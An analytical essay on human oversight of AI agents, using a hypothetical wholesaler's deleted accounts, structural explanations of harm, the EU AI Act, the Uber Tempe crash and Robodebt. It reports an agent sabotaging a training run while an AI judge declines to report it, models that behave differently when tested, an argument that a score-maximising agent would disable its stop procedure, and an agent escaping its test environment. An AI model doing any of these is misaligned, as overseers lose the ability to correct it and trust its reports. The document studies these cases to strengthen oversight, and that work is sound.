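The asymmetry is also why DeBardeleben thinks holding firms liable is not enough, since liability prevents harm only if it leads a firm to set up permissions, approvals and records before the agent acts. The case for liability still holds, because a firm that expects to pay for lost data has a reason to buy backups and issue logins with narrower access in advance.

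DeBardeleben proposes that the process suggesting an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A second AI system can do some of this work, but only if it differs enough from the first to notice what the first missed. He cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

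### Eight conditions for control

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive the requirements of good oversight from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if she has causal power (some action open to her would avert it), self-control (she is able to carry that action out), epistemic access (she knows about both the risk and the action) and fitting intentions (she wants to avert the risk). They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all four.

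Dividing the four further is useful because firms repair their parts in different ways. Epistemic access requires both information, which a better dashboard can supply, and competence, which takes training. Self-control requires time to pay attention and act. Causal power requires a way to stop the system, and is more effective if the firm can undo what has already happened and the system accepts correction. Fitting intentions amount to a motive to intervene. The tracing condition and DeBardeleben's argument add that someone must be answerable.

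*Information* was missing at the wholesaler, where the manager learned about the deletions from a salesman. An overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. Sometimes a vendor withholds this information, as with the court program COMPAS, whose method is a trade secret (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A court could solve that problem by ordering disclosure. Disclosure helps much less with recent AI models that detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, because even a complete record of the tests may then mislead readers.

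*Competence* lets an overseer recognise live customers in a list headed "duplicates". It tends to fade when the agent handles all the routine cases, because the manager then sees only the rare and difficult ones and loses the daily practice that would help her judge them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI system could do more cheaply, so that they keep their skills. A firm under pressure to save money could easily cancel this, since the savings would appear at once and the loss of skill only years later.

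*Time* depends on how fast the system works and how much else the overseer has to do. The manager was watching eleven other jobs. In management research, the span of control is the number of subordinates one person can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues think firms should set a similar limit for AI agents, which would vary with the task. Boredom can also make an overseer inattentive. Sterz and colleagues describe someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that no normal person could stay alert. A delay before each large deletion would give the manager more time, but if the system often asked her for confirmation, she would soon approve its requests by habit.

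*Power to stop or revoke* means that the overseer can intervene effectively. Sterz and colleagues call an ineffective intervention a pseudo-option, and their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. How much power the overseer needs depends on the system. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone using a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its ranking. For high-risk work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions that last no longer than the task, so that access ends even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

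An overseer with all of this may still lack a *motive* to intervene. If the manager stops a job that turns out to be harmless, everyone can see the delay she caused. If she lets a harmful one continue, she can share the blame with the vendor and the IT department, so she has reason to hesitate before pausing a job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work itself stimulating and meaningful, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests. More interesting work probably reduces boredom, but it would do little to change the incentives of a manager whose bonus depends on how many jobs finish on time.

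*Reversibility* limits the damage from the other failures. When something goes wrong, Tomašev and colleagues would let software automatically reassign a reversible task, but would require an immediate halt or a human decision for a critical, irreversible one. Backups make a deletion reversible only if the agent cannot reach them, and they cannot undo an email sent to 40,000 customers.

*Someone answerable* is a person or organisation that has to explain what happened and bear consequences for it. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides answerability into information about conduct, a competent body that can demand a justification, and the power to impose consequences. Answerability fails when nobody has the role, which becomes more likely as delegation chains grow longer, or when the role goes to somebody powerless. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the researcher Madeleine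 Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whom a firm places near a machine to absorb the blame, although she has no meaningful control over it. Blame of this kind may not make her more careful. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one.

*Corrigibility* is a system's tendency to accept correction, including shutdown. Rost takes the idea from the AI researcher Nate Soares and his colleagues, and extends it to institutions with the authority to correct or halt a system. Keeping that authority separate from corrigibility is clearer, because a firm can have an excellent stop procedure that its agent evades. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a finished job and 0 for an unfinished one, always finishes unless stopped, and estimates a 0.2 probability that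 its overseer will stop it. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the stop procedure alone and 1 if it disables it. An agent that only maximised this score would disable the procedure, even if it placed no value on its own survival. Real AI models do not simply maximise a score, so the example shows a pressure on them but does not predict what they will do.

Giving AI systems something to lose could make this worse. DeBardeleben notes that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects, so trying to remove the accountability asymmetry could make the system less corrigible. Too much compliance is also dangerous, because an agent that accepted corrections from anybody would obey an intruder posing as the manager.

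Another firm that installed the same model would get only part of what these conditions depend on, because some of it would stay at the wholesaler.

| Condition | What depends on the firm | What comes with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Logs, alerts and access to them | Accuracy of its reports |
| Competence | Hiring, training and practice | How hard its work is to check |
| Time | Workload and waiting periods | Its working speed |
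| Power to stop or revoke | Permissions and stop procedures | Its ability to get around them |
| Motive | Incentives and job design | Little |
| Reversibility | Backups and trial runs | Any tendency to prefer steps it can undo |
| Someone answerable | Roles and contracts | Little |
| Corrigibility | Rules about who may correct it | Its learned tendency to accept correction |

Of the eight requirements for control, only corrigibility is mainly a property of the system. The other seven are mainly governance conditions, although the system can make several of them harder to meet.

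One condition can partly make up for the lack of another. If the database itself can reject the agent's login, the manager can stop a deletion without the agent's cooperation. That works until the agent finds a way around the restriction, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026 when it escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability. Hourly backups that the agent can't reach would make up for a slow overseer, at least for deletions. The list therefore shows where control can fail, but a firm that lacks one condition may still have control.

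### The chance that an overseer stops a mistake

An overseer who has to stop an error in progress must succeed at several steps in a row. Suppose she notices 90% of harmful actions. She understands 80% of those she notices, acts in time on 70% of those she understands, and succeeds in stopping 95% of those she acts on in time. Each probability is conditional on success at the step before, so the chance that she stops a given harmful action is

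0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.4788,

or about 48%. The figures are invented, but none of them describes an incompetent person or a badly broken system, and she still misses more than half of the harmful actions.

| Step | Probability | Overall chance if it rises by 0.05 | Overall chance if it becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.90 | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Understand | 0.80 | 50.9% | 59.9% |
| Act in time | 0.70 | 51.3% | 68.4% |
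| Stop the system | 0.95 | 50.4% | 50.4% |

Improving the weakest step helps most. A small increase in one step's probability raises the overall chance by that increase times the product of the other three probabilities, and this product is largest for the step with the lowest probability. A firm that spent its whole budget on a perfect stop button would raise the overall chance from 47.9% to 50.4%. Giving the overseer enough time in every case would raise it to 68.4%.

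The rule compares equal increases in probability, but these may not cost the same. If raising the chance of noticing by five points costs a tenth as much as raising the chance of acting in time by five points, the firm should start with noticing. The steps can also affect each other. More alerts might raise the chance of noticing from 0.9 to 0.97, but if they left her so busy that the chance of acting in time fell from 0.7 to 0.6, the overall chance would drop to 44%.

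If two overseers fail independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the action is 1 − 0.5212², or about 73%. A second overseer helps less when both can fail for the same reason. If the agent finishes too quickly for anybody to stop it in 30% of cases, and the two are otherwise independent, the chance is only 63%. Adding more overseers would not help in those cases, but a compulsory delay might.

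Reversibility reduces the harm from actions that everybody missed. With one overseer, 52% of harmful actions go through. If the firm could fully undo 80% of those, about 10% of the original harmful actions would cause lasting harm. In this example, good backups prevent more lasting harm than perfecting any single step of the overseer's work, though they would not help with irreversible actions.

### The EU's rules for human overseers

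The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those firms use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop a system or have it developed for sale under their name, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and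 border control.

Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Together, the two articles deal well with information, competence and the power to intervene. Neither expressly requires the overseer to have enough time or a motive to intervene, although a court could interpret "necessary support" to include time. Sterz and colleagues consider their own four conditions more general and more useful in practice than the Act's provisions. They have a good case, at least on motive, because a deployer could assign a trained overseer with a working stop button, pay her by the number of cases she clears, and still appear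 to comply with the wording of both articles.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that removes duplicates from a wholesaler's customer database would probably fall into neither group.

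## What a structural explanation of harm claims and how it is tested

The wholesaler lacked several of the conditions for control, but this alone does not show that their absence caused the deletion. A firm can operate for years with a poor stop procedure and never need to use it. Anyone who blames the arrangement for a harm has to explain what the arrangement contributed, and philosophers worked on that problem long before AI agents existed.

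### One A for fifty students

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Garfinkel described a teacher who decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) uses the case to explain why the quality of Mary's exam only partly accounts for her grade. She got the A because her exam was the best. If ten students had written original and thoughtful exams, nine of them would still have missed it.

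The grading rule explains why there was one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. If each of the fifty students could get any of the three grades, there would be 3⁵⁰ possible results, or about 7 × 10²³. Only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!) of these, about 3 × 10¹⁵, have that distribution, so the rule excludes all but one in 227 million. Mary's work explains why she got the A, but not why there was only one. If Mary had been ill that day, another student would have got it.

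Haslanger follows Garfinkel in treating an explanation as an answer to a question, and the answer depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. For example, Mary got the A rather than Bob because she wrote a better exam, but she got it rather than Barack Obama because she was taking the course. The explanation for the wholesaler's lost accounts also depends on the contrast.

| Question | Contrast | Answer |
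|---|---|---|
| Why did this agent delete the accounts? | Another agent with the same login might have kept them | It misclassified them and did not wait for approval |
| Why could any agent delete them? | With a narrower login, none could have | The login allowed deletions without approval |
| Why did nobody stop it? | A manager with less to watch might have paused it | She was watching eleven other jobs |

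An investigator can fully answer the question in the top row without learning anything about the login. The same is true of the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted DeBardeleben to object to calling a model "rogue". He contrasts his structural account with a moralised one that leads people to demand a better-aligned model. The two accounts address different questions, so neither refutes the other.

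Structural explanations also tend to hold up better when the details change. Haslanger describes putting a treat inside a ball and throwing it for her dog. The ball rolls into a gully. She could trace every movement of the treat, but knowing that it was in the ball is more useful, because it would have ended up in the gully even if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger. Similarly, the wholesaler's login put the accounts at risk from any agent that misread its instructions, whatever the reason. But a programmer repairing the matching rule needs the details that this explanation leaves out.

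### Structures as causes

Haslanger holds that a structure explains what an individual does because the individual is part of a larger whole. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, finds this unhelpful because everyone is part of many wholes and most explain nothing. She discusses Jason, who loses his factory job after the city cancels the only bus that gets him there on time. He is also part of a family and a church community, but neither explains why he lost the job.

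Ross instead uses an interventionist account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first, against some background, would change the second. If the city restored the bus, Jason would keep his job, provided he was willing to go to work. If the bus had been running and he had chosen not to take it, his choice would explain the loss. The bus and his willingness are *interacting causes*, like the switch and the battery in a torch, which lights only when it has a battery and the switch is on.

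Ross still thinks that structure sometimes explains more than individual choice, because it can act as a *causal constraint*. Such a constraint limits which outcomes are possible, and people usually see it as separate from the process it limits. It also changes more slowly than other causes and shapes an outcome without triggering it. Ross illustrates this with the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a switch that an electrician can wire to either a light or a bell. Pressing the switch determines when something happens, while the wiring determines whether the light flashes or the bell rings.

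The wholesaler's login was separate from the agent, stayed the same for weeks and triggered nothing. But it left the agent more options than the cancelled bus left Jason. Jason had no way to reach work on time, so his character hardly mattered. With the same login, the agent could have listed the accounts and waited. The less a structure restricts what an agent can do, the more the result depends on the agent. Explanations of AI incidents often refer to a restriction that nobody imposed. On the interventionist account, the absence of a restriction can be a cause, because one can ask what would have happened if the restriction had been there.

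*Social structural explanation*, a survey of the philosophical debate, distinguishes structural explanations that depend on psychology from those that do not. The distinction is useful for incidents because the two kinds need different evidence. System records can show what the login allowed. If the explanation is that the manager hesitated to pause jobs because her bonus depended on finishing them, investigators also have to find out what she knew and wanted.

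### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) applied structural thinking to AI policy. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse, when people use a system unethically, and accidents, when a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. This focus leads policymakers to restrict a malicious user or improve a careless engineer, although the risk may stay much the same after any one person changes. After an avalanche, for example, asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

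They added a structural perspective, which considers how technology and the environment people act in affect each other. One of their examples is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one interpretation of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything or nothing, so the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed. Historians still dispute how much this mattered. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles, because a government that feared losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis. To show how the environment affects AI, they cite the 2018 Uber crash, which happened after engineers under pressure to impress had switched off an emergency brake.

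Later writers used the word "structural" in narrower and broader senses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake it does not know that it will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes systemic harms, which emerge from the actions of many agents and involve no single, acute event. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines structural risks more broadly, to cover risks from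 any interactions within the surrounding system, including its rules and incentives.

Whether the wholesaler's deletion counts as structural depends on the definition. It has structural causes in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because the firm's arrangements made it possible. It is not a structural risk in Shah and colleagues' sense, because narrower access for one login would have prevented it, and it is too sudden to be systemic in Bales's sense. Someone who says that few AI incidents are structural may therefore be using a strict definition rather than disagreeing about what caused them.

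Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily create. That is a sensible limit for a technical paper, but the harms it covers may still have structural causes. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to the older division between accident and misuse because he thinks "accident" makes an obvious risk that developers failed to take seriously sound like an unpredictable event.

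### Gradual disempowerment

According to some structural explanations, harm can occur without any AI system malfunctioning or disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that these institutions now serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions depend on people's labour and thought. That dependence keeps them tied to human interests even when nobody is trying to steer them. They report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century.

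If AI systems could do most work better and more cheaply than people, both supports would weaken. A strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that did not. The winners could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. In the milder version, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

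The wholesaler could contribute to this without any incident. Its manager lets an agent choose suppliers because competitors do, and later lets it set prices and hire staff. The agent follows her wishes each time. If she refuses to delegate, a competitor with lower costs takes her customers. This is a structural risk even under Shah and colleagues' strict definition, because no single manager, model or safety control could prevent it. Chin and colleagues consider the outcome similar to what they call loss of control. The example also shows that a society could lose control while every firm in it still controlled its own agents.

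Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also react to what they expect, so a widespread fear of losing influence to AI might provoke organised resistance before the loss occurs, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Different political systems might also adopt AI at very different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but expect economic pressure to undermine the attempt. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest against their assumption that resistance would fail everywhere.

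Another critic doubts that the scenario deserves priority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts it at about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by an extreme concentration of power. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerged. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* replies that critics tend to rely on one institution to fix another. States can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but a falling need for human participation would weaken all of them at once. This is a good reason to expect the safeguards to weaken together, but it does not show that all of them would fail.

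*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions currently serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they do not, both the predicted decline and the proposed remedies need revision. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree, but they would need a way to measure that degree to tell whether it was falling.

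*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests an earlier test. It expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. The thesis would gain some support if those teams won business from people working without AI while producing work that fitted human values less well. States that live on oil revenue also depend less on their citizens' work, so they offer a rougher comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The thesis would be easier to test if its defenders said when they expect people to lose influence. Without dates, they can say of any period in which people keep their influence that the loss is still to come.

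### How to test a structural explanation

The claim "poor governance caused the deletion" is too vague to test. It becomes testable when it states a contrast, such as "if the login had required approval, the live accounts would have survived." The contrast should name a change that somebody could have made, because a comparison with a firm that never makes mistakes would count against every arrangement equally.

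The most direct test is an *intervention* that changes the login and the model separately. The wholesaler could run the clear-out many times on a copy of its database, with the same agent but a login that requires approval. It could then restore the old login and run the same job with a different model. The first comparison alone might show that the login matters, but not whether a better model would have made the old login harmless.

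A firm that cannot experiment can *compare cases of harm with places where the same arrangement caused no harm*. Suppose investigators find that 45 of 50 firms whose agents deleted live data had issued broad logins. If 44 of 50 similar firms that lost nothing had also issued them, the finding would be weak evidence that broad logins caused the deletions. If only 15 had, the logins would look far more important. This comparison is impossible if every firm in the industry issues broad logins, because there are no firms without them to compare.

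Investigators can also *trace the mechanism*, and accident investigation has formal methods for this. If the manager's workload caused the loss, then a warning appeared, she missed it because she was watching another job, and she could still have stopped the agent at that point. If the records show that all 3,000 deletions finished within two seconds, her workload cannot explain the loss. Ross notes that scientists often establish a cause without knowing the steps in between, as in randomised trials. Tracing therefore matters most for single incidents, which nobody can repeat.

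Finally, the explanation should yield a *prediction that could fail*. Someone who blames the login might predict that requiring approval will cut wrongful deletions by at least three-quarters within six months, without any change to the model. Someone who blames the model might instead predict that the agent will start overwriting doubtful records once it can no longer delete them. The firm should write down both predictions before it changes the login, because either side could easily explain away the result later.

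### When two causes overlap

Tests like these may show that the model and its working conditions both matter. The following table gives invented rates of incidents per job for an agent.

| | Sound conditions | Weak conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 1% | 2% |
| Faulty model | 3% | 24% |

Suppose a firm with a faulty model and weak conditions has an incident rate of 24%. Repairing the conditions but keeping the model would cut the rate to 3%, removing 21/24, or 87.5%, of the incidents. Replacing the model but leaving the conditions alone would cut the rate to 2%, removing 22/24, or 91.7%. The two shares add up to 179%.

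The sum exceeds 100% because most of the incidents occur only when both faults are present. Weak conditions alone add one percentage point to the basic rate of 1%, and a faulty model alone adds two. If these effects were additive, the rate with both faults would be 4%. The remaining 20 points appear only when the faults occur together, so repairing either fault removes them. Bales makes a similar point about the wider harms of AI. He thinks they could be much worse in combination than separately, and he warns against double counting when attributing harm to each.

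How much credit each repair gets depends on which is made first. If the firm repairs the conditions before it replaces the model, the conditions get credit for 21 points and the model for 2. In the opposite order, the model gets 22 and the conditions 1. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives 12 points to the model and 11 to the conditions. That might be a fair way to split a bill between a vendor and its customer, but it does not identify which fault was the true cause of the incidents. That question has no answer here, just as nobody can say whether the switch or the battery really lit the torch.

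The firm's choice of repair still depends on cost and on which other models are in use. Suppose 1,000 jobs run under weak conditions across an industry, 900 with the sound model and 100 with the faulty one. The expected number of incidents is 42, with 18 from the sound model and 24 from the faulty one. Sound conditions everywhere would reduce the total to 12 (9 + 3), preventing 71% of incidents. Replacing every faulty model would reduce it to 20, preventing 52%. Better conditions would prevent more incidents across the industry, even though a firm with the faulty model would gain slightly more from replacing it.

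The cause would be much clearer if the faulty model led to incidents in 23% of jobs even under sound conditions. Repairing the conditions would then remove only about 4% of the incidents at the firm with both faults, while replacing the model would still remove 92%. It would be fair to blame the model and misleading to call the incidents a failure of governance. An investigator who looks only at firms with both faults cannot tell this case from the earlier one, because the incident rate at those firms is 24% in both.

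### Objections to structural explanations

Critics object that "governance failed" fits every incident after the fact, because someone can always name a missing approval step that would have prevented the loss. If the loss itself is the evidence that governance was weak, no incident could count against the explanation. The objection succeeds against the claim as people often make it, but not against one that names the missing condition and estimates how much difference it makes. The standard for sound conditions must also exist beforehand, for example in a written policy or common industry practice. In the invented case, sound conditions with a faulty model still produce incidents in 3% of jobs. Calling those conditions unsound just because incidents occurred would make the explanation unfalsifiable. People who blame the model can make the same mistake by treating every harmful action as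 proof that it was badly aligned.

It is also hard to say where governance ends, because people choose how to train a model. Imagining another firm with the same model shows where the boundary lies for the wholesaler, but not for the vendor. A regulator might find that the vendor rushed the training to meet a release date. Both explanations can be true, since one concerns why the accounts disappeared and the other why the model was faulty. Ross similarly notes that people create public policies, but that these stay fixed while an individual chooses among the options they leave. Investigators should draw the boundary before the comparison and keep it there. Some cases are still hard to classify. DeBardeleben notes that before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had reduced the system's refusals of cyber requests, a human decision about the test that also changed how the system behaved. An experimenter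 would do best to vary such a setting separately, although this means testing eight combinations instead of four.

Structural accounts may also excuse people who deserve blame. In a reply to Krueger, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. "Structural", he said, sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. The danger is real when a company would like its report to find that "the system" failed. But a structure excuses people only to the extent that it left them no reasonable alternative. The wholesaler's manager could not have watched twelve jobs closely, but the engineer could probably have issued a narrower login in a few minutes. Whoever gave the manager twelve jobs also made a choice. Investigators who use a structural explanation can therefore find more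 people who should answer for the harm, if they go on to ask who made the arrangement and who could have changed it.

Hindsight affects all of these judgements. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who knew how a historical episode ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who did not know. An investigator who knows that 3,000 accounts are gone will find the broad login more obviously dangerous than it seemed to the engineer who issued it. One remedy is to show reviewers the login settings of several firms, including some that lost nothing, without telling them which firms had losses. If they cannot pick out the wholesaler's settings, the engineer was probably no more careless than others in the same job. The login might still have caused the loss, because a whole industry can get used to a dangerous practice.

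## Inquiries into a car crash, a benefits system and a chatbot update

Investigators of air crashes and reactor accidents can rarely rerun the event, so they need a theory of how accidents happen to decide where to look. Three theories have shaped much of modern accident investigation, and an investigator would focus on something different at the wholesaler depending on which one they used.

### Three theories of accidents

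The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. He distinguished two kinds of cause. *Active failures* are mistakes and violations by the people who operate a system. *Latent conditions*, such as understaffing or poor design, come from managers and designers and may do no harm for years. At the wholesaler, the broad login was a latent condition that let the agent's mistake through.

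The picture can mislead because several defences, such as two overseers, may fail for the same reason. Investigators can also always find holes, and the picture doesn't show which one mattered most.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow attributed such accidents to these two properties more than to any faulty part or operator. He called them normal because they are inevitable, even if rare.

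Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, take Perrow's theory to imply that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time. That depends on how people use the AI, since a chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk to check is not tightly coupled to anything. Critics objected that Perrow underrated good management, pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. His theory is also hard to test because there is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling.

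Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. On her account, people at each level of a system, from legislators to operators, must enforce limits, such as "no live account may be deleted", on the level below. To do this, they need a way to act, feedback and an accurate picture of the process. An accident happens when control is inadequate, for example because somebody acts too late or receives no feedback. This explains how components that all work as designed can cause harm together. But analysts can describe almost any accident as a failure to enforce some limit, so they find many causes, and the method doesn't rank them or estimate how likely each was to do harm.

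### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

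| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
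| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before braking, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

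The NTSB determined that the *probable cause* was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while she was distracted by her phone. It listed three *contributing factors* at Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

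The NTSB listed the misclassification in neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors. It reasoned that experimental software is bound to make such errors, so Uber should have planned for them. That makes sense for an agency whose job is to recommend precautions, but the software was no less a cause of the crash. The term "probable cause" also does not mean that the operator's distraction mattered most. The NTSB applied it to the last person who could have prevented the crash, which is the habit Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised.

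The evidence against Uber is strong because the danger was foreseeable. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and experiments on supervision also show that long uneventful periods make people inattentive. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, considered the crash predictable and so refused to call it an accident, an objection similar to Krueger's.

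Several single changes would probably have prevented the crash, although removing the one-second delay would not.

| Single change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | Crash avoided or less severe | NTSB estimate that she would have had two to four seconds to respond |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 variations, impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors |
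| Uber's software from September 2018 | Crash avoided by braking more than four seconds earlier | Uber simulation |
| No one-second delay, everything else the same | Alarm and gradual slowing begin a second earlier, but the crash probably still happens | NTSB description of the software's design |

Removing the delay would have achieved little. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash, and the engineers had programmed it in that situation only to sound the alarm and slow the car gradually. The two simulations came from companies with an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found in closed-track tests that the standard Volvo avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed greatly before hitting it. Nobody tested whether a second operator would have prevented the crash.

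Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed the lack of emergency braking on engineers under pressure to impress. The NTSB recorded technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system: its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which commands should take priority, and left Volvo's system on, so it could have resolved the conflict earlier. Either better software or a better arrangement would probably have prevented the crash on its own, so neither the software nor the arrangement was the only cause.

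### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme used income averaging, not machine learning. It divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) describes this as an arithmetic estimate that an automated debt-recovery process treated as fact.

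Suppose Mia is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. While she is unemployed she correctly receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight, or A$7,150 in total. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. Averaging turns her A$26,000 for the year into A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125.

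On that basis she was entitled to only A$1,625 over the 13 fortnights, so she appears to owe A$5,525 when she owes nothing. The figures are invented, but Peter Whiteford, a social security expert, describes the same error in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Averaging assumes that people earn steadily throughout the year, and many people on benefits do not.

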